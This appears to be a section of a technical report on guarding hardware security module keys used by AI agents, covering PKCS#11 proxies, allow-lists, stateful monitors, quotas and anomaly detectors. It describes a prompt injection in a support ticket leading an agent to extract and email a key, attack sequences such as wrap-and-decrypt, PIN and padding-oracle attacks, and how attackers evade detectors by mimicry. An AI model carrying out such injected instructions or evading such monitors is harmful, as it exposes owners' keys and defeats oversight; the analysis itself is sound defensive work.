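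4. If the command passes, the proxy makes a new call to the manufacturer's library, which communicates with the device.

The client library makes a few basic checks, but Benadjila and colleagues rely on the proxy for security. The proxy also protects the manufacturer's library, which receives only requests that the proxy has rewritten. If an oversized input turns out to crash that library or let an attacker take it over, the owner can add a size limit to the filter without waiting for the manufacturer to fix it.

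Giving each client a separate process fixes a flaw in two earlier proxies, GNOME Keyring and pkcs11-proxy. They served all clients from one process, so a malicious client that had never logged in could use key handles another client had opened. Benadjila and colleagues also chose the programming language OCaml for the critical parts, because its automatic memory management and strict typing prevent many of the errors that let attackers take over a program.

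The filter can block whole functions, in which case the application gets an ordinary PKCS#11 error. It can also forbid weak mechanisms such as DES, an obsolete encryption algorithm. The owner can list the key labels that a client may use, and the filter removes all other keys from search results. When the client refers to a key by its handle, the filter looks up the key's label on the device and, if the label isn't on the list, responds as though the key did not exist. This prevents the client from using a forbidden key by guessing its handle.

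Other rules concern a key's attributes. Researchers had found devices that, contrary to the standard, revealed the value of a sensitive key to any program that requested it directly. Caml Crush checks the key's attributes before it forwards such a request. It can also prevent a key from having both the wrap and decrypt attributes, a combination that lets an attacker recover other keys. If a client tries to add one of these attributes, the filter first checks on the device whether the key already has the other. The feature list in Debian's *caml-crush-clients* also includes forcing programs to use the device in read-only mode.

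An owner can run several copies of Caml Crush with different rules in front of the same device. The software company could give the release assistant a copy that shows only R, blocks wrapping and forbids raw RSA. The assistant would not see K, but the proxy would still sign the attacker's file.

Caml Crush is only partly an allow-list. Its label rule lists the labels a client may use, but the example mechanism rule from Benadjila and colleagues lists forbidden mechanisms. Lists of forbidden items become outdated as an interface grows. PKCS#11 had 68 functions when ANSSI built the proxy and now has just over a hundred. Version 3.2 added C_WrapKeyAuthenticated, a second way to export a key. A proxy that forbade only C_WrapKey would let this new function through once a developer added support for it.

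#### What the filtering costs in speed

Benadjila and colleagues report that the proxy itself causes no significant slowdown, because the connection to the device is usually slower than the proxy's own processing. Filtering adds more delay, since the filter often has to query the device for a key's label or attributes before it can judge a command. The slides for their 2014 talk, *buy it, use it, break it ... fix it*, compare direct access, the proxy without filtering, and the proxy with filtering. They ran the comparison on an HSM card inside a computer, a network HSM and a smart card.

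The added delay was negligible for asymmetric operations such as RSA signatures, which take the device a relatively long time. It was higher for symmetric operations such as AES encryption, though on the HSMs it shrank as the load increased. Calderon (2014), in *mod_gnutls + pkcs11 = less data leaked*, also found a negligible slowdown in preliminary tests with a web server and keys held in software. The proxy and the web server ran on the same computer, and Calderon expected slower responses if they ran on separate ones. These results are more than ten years old. The delay would still hardly matter to a company that signs two releases a day, but a payment network that encrypts thousands of small messages a second would need to test its own equipment.

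#### Where Caml Crush falls short

Each client's process keeps its own record of earlier calls and does not share it with the other processes. Benadjila and colleagues considered connecting the processes but expected this to make the code considerably more complex. For the release assistant, a quota stored in the filter would restart with every new connection, so the count has to be kept somewhere that all the processes share. The separation also makes it harder to recognise attacks that combine several permitted commands, which Caiazza, Focardi and Squarcina, in *Run-time analysis of PKCS#11 attacks*, try to detect from a log of all calls.

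Stanley-Oakes examined the two sets of rules that Caml Crush provides for safe key wrapping and found both insufficient. One set attaches a key's attributes to its wrapped form and protects them with an authentication code, so that nobody can change them before the key returns to the device. But Caml Crush computes that code with a secret stored unencrypted in its configuration file. An attacker who obtains the secret can forge the code and recover any extractable key. A comment in the source code advises owners to keep the secret in a hardware device instead.

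The other set of rules gives keys separate purposes when the device creates them, but wrapping a key and unwrapping it again can change its purpose. For example, an encryption key can return as a key for authentication codes. Stanley-Oakes shows that some encryption and authentication methods are secure with separate keys but completely insecure with a shared one. Not every real pair of methods necessarily fails, but the owner would have to know that the particular pair was safe.

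Neither flaw would affect the release assistant, because the policy above does not let it wrap or unwrap keys. If a connection does not need key management, its owner can avoid a difficult set of rules by blocking all key-management commands on it.

### Lists built into devices and cloud services

Some HSMs and key services have their own allow-lists, which continue to work if the validation layer fails. Payment HSMs, for example, which banks use to process card transactions and PINs, accept a fixed set of host commands, which are commands sent by the bank's computers. Each has a specific purpose, such as re-encrypting a customer's PIN for another bank. On Thales's payShield 10K, administrators can switch off host commands the bank doesn't need. They do this through the device's management tools, so an application that can only send host commands cannot switch them back on.

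These switches are simple and hard to get wrong, but disabling a command removes it for every application that uses the device. If one application needs to export keys and another doesn't, the bank needs a second device or a separate filter.

Thales's general-purpose Luna HSMs offer finer control through partitions. A partition behaves like a small HSM with its own keys and login. Its policies can forbid wrapping private or secret keys, raw RSA operations, multipurpose keys, and changes to existing keys' attributes. Loosening some of these policies erases the partition's contents, so an intruder with administrator rights can't always enable an export function and then use it on the keys already there.

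The software company could keep R in a partition that forbids wrapping and put K in another, with a different login. Even if an attacker fully controlled the release assistant's adapter, the adapter's login would give him no access to K. K has to remain extractable for backups, but PKCS#11 offers further protection for it. As Stanley-Oakes explains, the owner can mark a key so that the device will wrap it only under a key marked as trusted. Only the security officer can mark a key as trusted, so a compromised adapter could not export K under an ordinary key. The company would also have to ensure that the trusted backup key could not decrypt ordinary data.

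Cloud providers let customers use keys that remain in the provider's HSMs. In Amazon's Key Management Service (AWS KMS), every key has a policy that specifies who may perform which operations on it, and AWS refuses any request that no policy permits. The policy can also restrict the signing algorithm. For R, the company could limit the release assistant's account to signing with RSA-PSS and SHA-256. AWS fixes a key's purpose when the customer creates it, so a signing key can never be used to decrypt. The service also has no operation that exports the private key. Google's Cloud KMS is slightly stricter about algorithms, because each version of a key has only one and the caller can't choose another.

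Several policy documents may apply to one cloud key. AWS's default key policy, for example, lets the customer's administrators grant access through separate policies attached to users and programs. An owner who reads only the key's own policy might therefore overlook another program with permission to sign. Before relying on that policy, the owner should list every user and program that can use the key and test that a forbidden request fails.

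These built-in lists work well as a second barrier behind the validation layer. They cannot replace it, because none of the settings described here compares a hash with the build that the release manager approved.

### What a strict list costs

A strict list blocks legitimate work whenever the work changes before the company updates the list. The urgent security fix in the table is one example. Another is replacing R with a new key, whose fingerprint will not match the old entry. The company will also have to edit the policy when it adopts a new signing algorithm, as many organisations are doing to protect against future quantum computers.

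Where the list sits affects how much upkeep it needs. A list in a proxy has to permit the signing functions and every housekeeping function that a signing program uses. An updated program may call a housekeeping function that isn't on the list, and then it stops working until someone adds that function. A list in the MCP server needs only one entry for signing, because the server handles the housekeeping itself.

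Benadjila and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the rules for creating keys. Under the stricter approach, an application must choose one of a few approved sets of attributes when it creates a key, and can never change those attributes. This follows the PKCS#11 standard, but an application that creates a key first and sets its attributes later will fail. The alternative, in which wrapped keys carry authenticated attributes, is incompatible with the standard because it changes the format of a wrapped key.

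An owner can avoid some of these failures by first running the layer for a few weeks to record commands without blocking them, then writing the list from that record. Someone who understands the work has to review each entry, since the record may include mistakes or even an attack. The record will probably also omit rare tasks, such as replacing a key each year.

Strict lists suit programs with narrow, repetitive jobs. The release assistant needs only one of the eight families of PKCS#11 commands, one key and one mechanism, and its entry might change once or twice a year. A tool for administering the whole HSM has to create, export and delete many kinds of keys, so its list could become too broad to stop much. It would be better to let people use that tool but not the model.

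The consequences of a mistake are another reason for the release assistant's list to be strict. If the list wrongly refuses a release, the company loses a few hours while someone corrects the entry. If a loose list lets K out in a form that an attacker can decrypt, the company has to re-encrypt all its customers' data under a new key, and it cannot protect data the attacker has already copied.

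## How can permitted commands add up to an attack, and can a monitor see it?

An allow-list checks each command by itself. This keeps the release assistant from exporting K, because its list permits only signing. Other programs need longer lists. Suppose the software company adds a maintenance agent that backs up keys and decrypts customers' records for the support team. Its list has to permit generating, wrapping and unwrapping keys, as well as encrypting and decrypting data. An attacker who can put text into a support ticket may be able to extract K using only commands on that list.

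### Wrapping a key, then decrypting it

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, described the simplest way to do this. On the company's HSM it would take three steps:

1. The agent calls C_GenerateKey to create a new key, W, with both the wrap and the decrypt attribute.
2. It calls C_WrapKey to wrap K under W. The HSM returns a ciphertext, c, which is K encrypted under W.
3. It calls C_Decrypt with W and c. The HSM returns the plaintext, which is K.

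The HSM permits every step because users may create keys, K is extractable, and W has the attributes that the commands require. K's sensitive attribute blocks a direct request for its value, but nothing in c marks it as a wrapped key, so the HSM decrypts c like any other data. The attacker doesn't have to break any encryption or learn W's value. K then passes through the adapter into the agent program, and an injected instruction could make the agent email it to someone.

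If K had the wrap and decrypt attributes, the attacker wouldn't need W. In *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!*, Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker wraps a key under itself and then decrypts the result.

The documentation was slow to reflect this. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, criticise the 2014 edition of the PKCS#11 usage guide for assuring readers that a sensitive key always remains sensitive. The key's sensitive attribute does stay set throughout the attack, but its value leaks anyway.

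### Why the attributes have to be permanent

Forbidding any key from having both the wrap and decrypt attributes does not prevent the attack, because PKCS#11 lets a program change these attributes later. The attacker can create W with only the wrap attribute, wrap K, switch W's wrap attribute off and its decrypt attribute on, and then decrypt c. Secgroup has published this variant as a few lines of code. W never has both attributes at once, so checking its current attributes does not reveal the attack.

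Delaune, Kremer and Steel, in *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11* (2008), therefore make the conflicting attributes "sticky", so nobody can switch them off once they are set. If the wrap attribute is sticky, a key without it has never wrapped anything, and the device can safely let that key decrypt. A sticky attribute thus gives the device a limited record of how a program has used a key.

Delaune and colleagues then used a model checker, a program that searches through every state a system can reach, to find out whether this was enough. It wasn't. They added one restriction after another, and for a while the model checker kept finding new attacks:

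| Restrictions on keys | Attack found | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the standard | Wrap the target key, then decrypt it | 4.5 seconds |
| No key may both wrap and decrypt | Encrypt a key the attacker knows, unwrap it into the device, and wrap the target under it | 7.6 seconds |
| Also, no key may both encrypt and unwrap | Wrap a key under itself, unwrap it as a second copy, then wrap the target with one copy and decrypt with the other | 1.9 seconds |
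| Also, no key may both wrap and unwrap | None | 1 minute 1 second |
| The same, with public-key pairs added | Encrypt a known key under a public key, unwrap it with the private key, and wrap the target under it | 10 minutes 30 seconds |

The attacker in the second row knows the value of the key he imported, so he can decrypt the target on his own computer and never asks the device to decrypt anything. A rule that only flagged suspicious decrypt commands would miss this attack.

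The attack in the third row gets around sticky attributes because each attribute applies to only one stored copy of a key. As Clulow had pointed out, a wrapped key carries no record of its attributes, so unwrapping it can leave the device with two copies of the same key that have conflicting permissions.

The fourth row's restriction stops this but is inconvenient, because a symmetric backup key that can wrap but not unwrap can back up K but not restore it.

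Delaune and colleagues also tested letting only trusted keys wrap K. This failed too at first, because the attacker could export the trusted key wrapped under an ordinary one and then use the trusted key to recover K. The attack no longer worked in the model once the trusted key had the same protection as K.

### What Tookan found on real devices

Manufacturers often add their own restrictions to PKCS#11, so an attack on the standard may not work on a particular product. *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) describes Tookan, an automated tool that tests individual devices. Tookan sends commands to a device to determine which functions it supports, builds a model of the device and uses a model checker to search that model for attacks. If it finds one, it runs the same commands on the device itself to rule out attacks that exist only in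 the model.

The researchers tested 17 commercial tokens. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functionality. A later table on Secgroup's project page lists 18 devices, ten of them vulnerable. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable. The rest were safe because they lacked this function, so none of the manufacturers had found a way to offer it securely.

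The table also gives the first attack that Tookan found on each device. On three, it was a form of wrap-and-decrypt. Six others returned the value of a sensitive key on request, which the standard forbids. The tenth revealed keys marked unextractable. A filter that judges one command at a time, such as Caml Crush, could block the last two kinds of request, but stopping wrap-and-decrypt requires either banning one of the functions or keeping some record of earlier commands.

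These were USB tokens and smart cards, and the results are about 16 years old, so they don't show how many of today's data-centre HSMs are vulnerable. The table does include a software simulator of an Eracom HSM, which was open to wrap-and-decrypt. According to Steel's *The Tookan device API analyser*, the team notified all seven manufacturers at least five months before publication. RSA issued a security advisory and Aladdin sent a two-page reply, but the others hardly responded. An owner should test wrap-and-decrypt on a spare device with a worthless key before relying on the manufacturer's protection.

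### What a formal model can prove

A formal model replaces the HSM with rules about what an attacker can learn. For example, Delaune and colleagues' rule for wrapping one symmetric key under another amounts to this:

```
attacker has handles for keys x and y
x has the wrap attribute
y is extractable
=> attacker learns y encrypted under x
```

The model's state consists of everything the attacker knows and the current attributes of every key. The model checker applies the rules in every possible order and looks for a state in which the attacker knows the value of a sensitive key. If it runs out of new states without finding one, no sequence of the modelled commands, of any length, reveals a sensitive key. Ordinary testing can't establish this because it covers only the sequences somebody thought to try.

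However, such a proof depends on several assumptions, including a limit on the number of keys and handles. A configuration that is safe with three keys might conceivably fail with ten. Delaune and colleagues fixed these numbers in advance because without a limit the general problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. Even with a limit, adding handles often produced a model too large for their server's 4 GB of memory.

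The model also assumes perfect encryption, where nobody can decrypt anything without the right key. This excludes attacks that Clulow had found. PKCS#11 has a function that derives a new key by combining an existing one with data the caller chooses. An attacker can use it to create 65,536 variants of a target key, encrypt the same known text with each, and search by brute force for any one of them. For DES, this reduces the search to about 2^39 trial encryptions, which a $1,000 circuit board could complete in 22 hours. Few owners still use DES, but the example shows how a real device can leak a key that is safe in the model.

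The model also covers only some of the commands (Delaune and colleagues left out key derivation and signing). It assumes that the device follows the rules, but the tokens that returned sensitive keys on request broke them.

Later work removed some of these limits. In *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security APIs*, Biehl and Künnemann (2024) used ProVerif, which analyses security protocols and can handle an unlimited number of keys. ProVerif may report false attacks, so they extended it to turn each reported attack into a program that the owner can run against the device. In their experiments, finding an attack never took more than five minutes, and the resulting programs always worked. The company could use such a tool whenever it changed the maintenance agent's permissions.

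Focardi and Luccio proved a configuration secure for any number of users, keys and sessions, within a core part of PKCS#11 limited to symmetric encryption. They divide the HSM's users into normal users, key managers and the security officer. An agent would log in as a normal user and could call every function open to such users. The configuration has five rules:

1. Every important key is either unextractable or marked so that only trusted keys can wrap it.
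2. The security officer marks a key as trusted only if a key manager created it.
3. These wrapping keys can wrap and unwrap but never encrypt or decrypt data.
4. They are themselves unextractable.
5. The device generates them, so nobody outside knows their values.

The third rule blocks wrap-and-decrypt. The fourth stops an attacker from making a second copy of a trusted key, and the fifth stops him from importing a wrapping key he knows. Unlike Delaune and colleagues' restrictions, these rules let one backup key both export and restore K.

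The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control the security officer's account or a key manager's, and that normal users can use a key manager's keys without changing their attributes. Standard PKCS#11 doesn't guarantee the second condition, but Focardi and Luccio found that AWS CloudHSM does through its command for sharing keys.

For the software company, this configuration would be a better first defence than a monitor, because it protects K even if the maintenance agent sends every command it can. But the proof covers only the secrecy of keys, so the configuration would not prevent an attacker from using R to sign a malicious release.

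### A monitor that remembers

Owners who can't reconfigure their devices, or who depend on old programs that need conflicting attributes, can add a stateful monitor, which checks each new command against earlier ones. Caiazza and colleagues built a prototype that wraps the PKCS#11 library. The wrapper passes on every call but logs only calls to six functions: generating a key, setting attributes, wrapping, unwrapping, encrypting and decrypting. A separate analyser checks the log for attacks.

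Each log entry contains the name of the function and identifiers for the keys. Where relevant, it also has six digits that record whether a key is stored permanently, is sensitive, and can encrypt, decrypt, wrap and unwrap. Their example of wrap-and-decrypt has four lines, shown here with the function names tidied up:

```
GenerateKey  KeyIdA  000110
WrapKey      KeyIdA  KeyIdB  DBB2A24842E91C5D
DecryptInit  KeyIdA
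Decrypt      DBB2A24842E91C5D  75C3234CE14954D5
```

The first line creates key A with the decrypt and wrap attributes, and the analyser immediately gives a warning. The second wraps the sensitive key B under A and records the ciphertext. The last two lines decrypt that ciphertext with A, and the analyser then reports an attack.

In the last line, the long number on the right is the value of B. The log therefore contains the key that the attacker was trying to steal, along with the output of every legitimate decryption. Anyone who adopted the design should leave these outputs out of the log, since the analyser doesn't need them to recognise this attack. The entry also shows that the HSM had already returned B by the time the analyser read the line. To prevent the attack, the monitor has to check the ciphertext before it forwards the decrypt command:

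```
wrapped = saved set of (key identifier, ciphertext) pairs

when WrapKey(wrapping_key, target_key) returns ciphertext:
    save (identifier(wrapping_key), ciphertext) in wrapped
    then release ciphertext to the caller

before forwarding Decrypt(key, ciphertext):
    if (identifier(key), ciphertext) is in wrapped:
        refuse and alert the owner
    otherwise:
        forward the command
```

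The set has to survive a restart. Otherwise, the attacker could wrap K, wait for the monitor to restart and then decrypt the result. The analyser also keeps its records of deleted keys, because an attacker might delete a key and import it again.

#### How the monitor recognises a key

The rule works only if the monitor can recognise the same key under different names. It can't rely on handles, because two copies of one key have different handles. Labels are even less reliable. *Formal Analysis of Key Integrity in PKCS#11* (Falcone and Focardi, 2010) showed on several USB tokens that an attacker could copy a key's label onto his own key and delete the original.

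Caiazza and colleagues instead have the device encrypt a fixed value under each key and use the result as the key's identifier. Copies of a key have the same identifier, different keys almost certainly have different ones, and the identifier doesn't reveal the key. The monitor can therefore catch an attacker who wraps with one copy of a key and decrypts with another.

But some keys aren't allowed to encrypt. For these, the prototype briefly switches the encrypt attribute on, computes the identifier and switches the attribute off again. During that interval, an attacker could use the key to encrypt a key of his own and then unwrap the result into the device. Caiazza and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that their analyser would detect the attack, but they accept that owners don't want a monitor to tamper with their keys. The method also doesn't work with sticky attributes, because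 the monitor couldn't switch a sticky encrypt attribute off again. An owner who has made the device safer with sticky attributes would need another way to identify keys.

The extra encryption also adds overhead, because the prototype repeats it each time a program uses a key. Caiazza and colleagues suggest pairing the identifier with the key's ID attribute, so the monitor could look up the identifier instead of repeating the encryption. This would be safe only if the agent couldn't change the ID, for the same reason that labels are unsafe.

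#### How much the monitor catches

Caiazza and colleagues claim that their analyser detects all the key-management attacks in two earlier works: *Formal Analysis of PKCS#11 and Proprietary Extensions* (Delaune, Kremer and Steel, 2010), a longer version of the study described above, and an introductory text on this kind of analysis. This provides useful evidence that a log of six functions contains enough information to recognise the known attacks, but little evidence about attacks that nobody had published. Caiazza and colleagues give no figures for false alarms or speed.

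Matching exact ciphertexts may also be too narrow. Some encryption modes encrypt each block of data separately. If K fills two blocks, an attacker could submit each half of the wrapped key in its own decrypt command, and neither half would match the saved ciphertext. The monitor can prevent this by refusing to decrypt anything with a key that has ever wrapped another key, and refusing to wrap with a key that has ever decrypted data. This stricter rule has the same effect as sticky attributes, but it covers every copy of a key that the monitor can identify. It would break a program that legitimately used one key for both purposes, so the owner should first check whether one exists.

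The monitor also can't record operations that happen outside the device. An attacker can encrypt a key with the device's public key on his own computer and then ask the device to unwrap it, and the monitor will record only the unwrapping. The owner could permit unwrapping only for ciphertexts that the monitor recorded the device creating, but this would also block keys wrapped by other devices.

Keys shared between devices cause a similar problem. If the company has two HSMs that both hold W, an attacker could wrap K on one and decrypt it on the other, and each device's own monitor would record only half of the attack. Caiazza and colleagues list this as a challenge without claiming to have solved it. Their identifiers would probably help, since W would produce the same one on both devices, but the monitors would have to share their records before either device answered a command. If the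 connection failed, they would have to refuse some legitimate commands.

### Attacks that show only in repetition

The commands in a wrap-and-decrypt attack come in a recognisable order. Other attacks repeat one ordinary command with small changes until the answers reveal a secret. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) describes such an attack on the HSMs that banks use to check customers' PINs.

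In one common method of deriving a PIN, the HSM encrypts the customer's account number with a secret key and takes the first four digits of the result. These digits are hexadecimal (0 to 9 and A to F), so the HSM uses a decimalisation table to convert them to decimal. The usual table leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and turns A to F into 0 to 5. If the four digits are 4, 7, 7 and A, the PIN is 4770. The command that checks a PIN is vulnerable because it accepts the table as an input.

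An attacker with access to the command submits 0000 as the trial PIN, along with a table that turns every digit into 0 except 7, which becomes 1. For this customer the HSM calculates 0110, which doesn't match 0000, so it rejects the PIN. The attacker now knows that the real PIN contains a 7. If he does the same for 3, the HSM calculates 0000 and accepts, so the PIN contains no 3. (For digits from 0 to 5, he has to change two entries in the table, because two hexadecimal digits lead to each.)

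Ten such commands reveal which digits the PIN contains. If it contains three different digits, as in this example, 36 four-digit PINs are possible. Any other number of different digits leaves fewer. The attacker then tries these PINs with the normal table, so he needs at most 10 + 36 = 46 commands. Bond and Zieliński reduced the average to about 15 by choosing each table based on the earlier answers, compared with about 5,000 for ordinary guessing.

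The padding-oracle attacks of 2012 used error messages in a similar way. Before RSA encrypts a key, an older standard called PKCS#1 v1.5 adds padding that begins with the bytes 00 and 02. When a device unwraps the key, it checks the padding and returns an error if the format is wrong. Suppose an attacker has intercepted a wrapped key, c, whose padded plaintext is m. If the public key consists of the modulus n and the exponent e, he can choose a number s and submit

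c′ = c × s^e mod n.

The device decrypts this to m × s mod n. Its reply shows whether that number begins with the bytes 00 02, which rules out many possible values of m. After enough different choices of s, only one value remains, and it contains the wrapped key.

The Register's *Crypto boffins* (2012) reports that the researchers altered the ciphertext thousands of times. The attack took 13 minutes on RSA's SecurID 800, 22 minutes on a Siemens device and 89 minutes on a Gemalto one. RSA replied that the attack posed no practical risk and exposed only encrypted data, not the private keys stored on the device. That distinction matters little when the encrypted data is itself a key. If the software company had wrapped its backups of K with RSA encryption and this padding, an attacker who had a backup file could recover K without sending any wrap or decrypt commands.

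The ciphertext rule above would miss both attacks, because the PIN attack involves no wrapping and each altered ciphertext in the padding attack is new to the monitor.

### What a quota can stop

These attacks do show up as a large number of commands, which suggests a quota. An attack that needs n commands takes n/q days if the layer allows q a day. A padding attack that needed 10,000 attempts would take 1,000 days at ten a day. Counting failed unwraps is better than counting all unwraps, since a working backup program rarely submits a malformed key. The company could then set a low limit without interfering with normal work.

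Quotas work less well for short secrets. Each PIN check returns yes or no, so k checks can divide the possible PINs into at most 2^k groups. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, and 2^13 is 8,192, so no method is guaranteed to find every PIN in fewer than 14 checks. Bond and Zieliński's average of 15 checks is close to this limit.

If the bank allows three checks per account, the attacker can distinguish at most eight groups of PINs. His best guess afterwards is right for at most 8 PINs in 10,000, or 0.08%. That protects an individual customer fairly well, but an attacker who could do this to a million accounts might obtain up to 800 PINs. The bank can't prevent this with a low limit on total checks, because legitimate use by its customers requires millions of them.

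A quota doesn't stop an attack that fits within it, such as wrap-and-decrypt, which needs one wrap and one decrypt. An attacker can also use up the quota to block honest requests. Clulow describes the same problem with devices that lock after too many wrong PINs, and mentions delays between attempts as an alternative. A delay of a few seconds after each failed unwrap would slow the padding attack considerably while still letting the backup program work.

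Simple allow-list rules about a command's parameters are better remedies for both repetition attacks than counting. The bank can allow only one decimalisation table, so that a PIN check reveals no more than an ordinary guess does. The software company can forbid PKCS#1 v1.5 padding for wrapped keys. Returning the same error for every failed unwrap would also slow the padding attack but not end it, because the attacker would still learn something from each success. Quotas are most useful when the owner has to keep a weak command for old equipment, or doesn't yet know that a command is weak.

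### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it. Whether a sequence of steps violates the policy must also depend on that sequence alone, not on other sequences that might have happened.

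Some of the rules that an HSM's owner might want meet these conditions, and others don't:

| Policy | Can a watching monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A key that has wrapped another key never decrypts data | Yes | The first such decryption is the violation |
| R signs at most twice a day | Yes | The third signature is the violation |
| Every approved release eventually gets a signature | No | However long the wait, the signature could still come |
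| The HSM's replies reveal nothing about a PIN | No | This depends on what the HSM would have replied for a different PIN |

The last row shows why the repetition attacks are hard for a monitor to handle. Each sequence of PIN checks could be a customer's typing errors, and whether it leaks information depends on the answers that other PINs would have produced. The owner can instead enforce a quota, which is a safety property, but it blocks some harmless sequences and permits some harmful ones. Fixing the decimalisation table avoids this difficulty because it changes what callers can ask.

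Schneider's result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and a real monitor may fall short of it because it doesn't observe all the relevant events. For example, "R never signs a file that the release manager has not approved" is a safety property, since the violation happens at the moment of signing. A monitor couldn't enforce it from PKCS#11 commands alone, but could if it also recorded the manager's approvals with the hashes of the approved files.

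## Can a model of normal use pick out the unauthorised commands?

A stateful monitor looks for sequences already identified as attacks. An anomaly detector instead builds a statistical model of normal use from past records and flags commands or sequences that depart from it. It can catch an attack that nobody has described, but it also flags new, harmless events. It has no information about what the key's owner approved.

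### Learning what is normal

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied this idea to system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Their detector records which calls follow which within a short window. Suppose the window covers four calls, and a program normally produces the first of these sequences:

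```
normal:  open  read  mmap  mmap  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
new:     open  read  mmap  open  open  getrlimit  mmap  close
```

The detector records from the normal sequence, for example, that "read" can come directly after "open" and that "mmap" can come two places after "open". The new sequence differs only in its fourth call, but this creates four pairs that the detector has not recorded, such as "open" directly after "open". A sequence of eight calls contains 18 pairs at most three places apart, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

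Forrest and colleagues trained the detector on sendmail, an email delivery program, using 112 test messages that covered as many normal uses as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct database entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With a window of six, other common programs had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% against the sendmail database.

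Attacks on sendmail were harder to distinguish. One that gave the attacker full control of the machine had a rate of 4.1%, but one that abused an old feature for decoding attachments had a rate of only 0.3%. A harmless configuration error that bounced messages between two machines had a rate of 1.8%, so any threshold low enough to catch the decoding attack would also have flagged the error.

The detector will raise false alarms if its record of normal use omits legitimate behaviour, and it will learn to accept any attack that the record contains. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour from both artificial tests and live use.

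### A detector for the release key

A detector can use the function, key, caller and time of each HSM command, as well as the rate and order of commands. Suppose the software company has records of 198 past commands that used release key R. All were signing requests from the release assistant, and each followed a search for the key. Two came outside working hours, and seven came within an hour of an earlier signature.

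A simple detector scores a new command by estimating the probability p of each of its features and adding up the values of −log₂ p. Common features add almost nothing to the score, and rare ones add a lot. The detector adds one imaginary example of each alternative to its counts so that unseen events don't get a probability of zero. A function it has never seen then has a probability of 1/200, and a command outside working hours has a probability of 3/200.

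| Command | Unusual features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the attacker's file at 11:00 | None | 0.1 |
| Sign the approved 4.2 build five minutes later | Second signature within an hour | 4.7 |
| Sign an urgent security fix at 03:00 | Time | 6.1 |
| Wrap K at 11:00 | Function and key | 15.4 |

The detector easily flags the attempt to export K, but the assistant's allow-list already blocks this command. It does much worse on signatures. The attacker's file comes first, so its signature looks normal and the legitimate one looks suspicious. A threshold of 5 would flag the security fix and miss the malicious release, and any threshold low enough to catch the malicious release would still flag the fix.

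### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose an HSM receives one million commands a day, ten of which are unauthorised. The detector flags 99% of the unauthorised commands and only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the alerts are genuine. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to intrusion detection and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. People tend to overlook how rare the event is. Axelsson gives the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

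For the HSM, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last 1% of attacks:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%. If the detector instead caught every attack but kept the 0.1% rate, the company would get one more true alert every ten days and still have 1,000 false ones a day.

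### Attackers who stay inside the pattern

The calculation assumes that the detector still catches 99% of attacks after attackers learn how it works. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed why this is doubtful. In a mimicry attack, the attacker achieves a goal through actions that match the detector's model of normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto adapted an existing attack so that pH, a detector based on the method of Forrest and colleagues, no longer detected it.

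An attacker can wait until a harmful action would look normal, or add harmless actions around it until the sequence resembles one the detector has learned. The attacker can also keep a normal sequence and change only the arguments. A detector that ignores arguments cannot distinguish opening the system's password file from opening an ordinary library file. Wagner and Soto reported that almost all detectors of this kind ignored arguments at the time.

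Later detectors did examine the arguments, but this doesn't help much with signatures. The argument that matters is a hash, and every legitimate release has a hash that is new to the detector. The attacker's hash is also new, so the detector can't distinguish it from a legitimate one.

A prompt injection gives an attacker less precise control than Wagner and Soto assume, because the model may ignore the instruction or carry it out at the wrong time. But an attacker targeting a release key needs little precision if one ordinary-looking signature is enough. Mimicry restricts a padding-oracle attack more, because keeping to the normal rate of failed unwraps slows the attacker down much as a quota would. However, if the detector keeps retraining on recent commands, a patient attacker can raise the rate gradually until the attack looks normal.

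### Narrow work and varied models

A narrow workload should make detection easier. Forrest and colleagues point out that if every possible sequence appears in normal use, no sequence can be abnormal. The release assistant's normal use is about as narrow as possible, since it has one function, one key and at most two signatures a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 730 commands a year would produce less than one false alert on average. The share of alerts that are genuine still depends on how often attacks occur, but there would be few enough false alerts to investigate each one properly.

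The same low volume makes the detector hard to evaluate. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need to test it on about 300,000 normal commands with no false alarms. At two commands a day, that would take about 400 years. A payment HSM could supply that many commands within hours, but it would also need the lower false-alarm rate.

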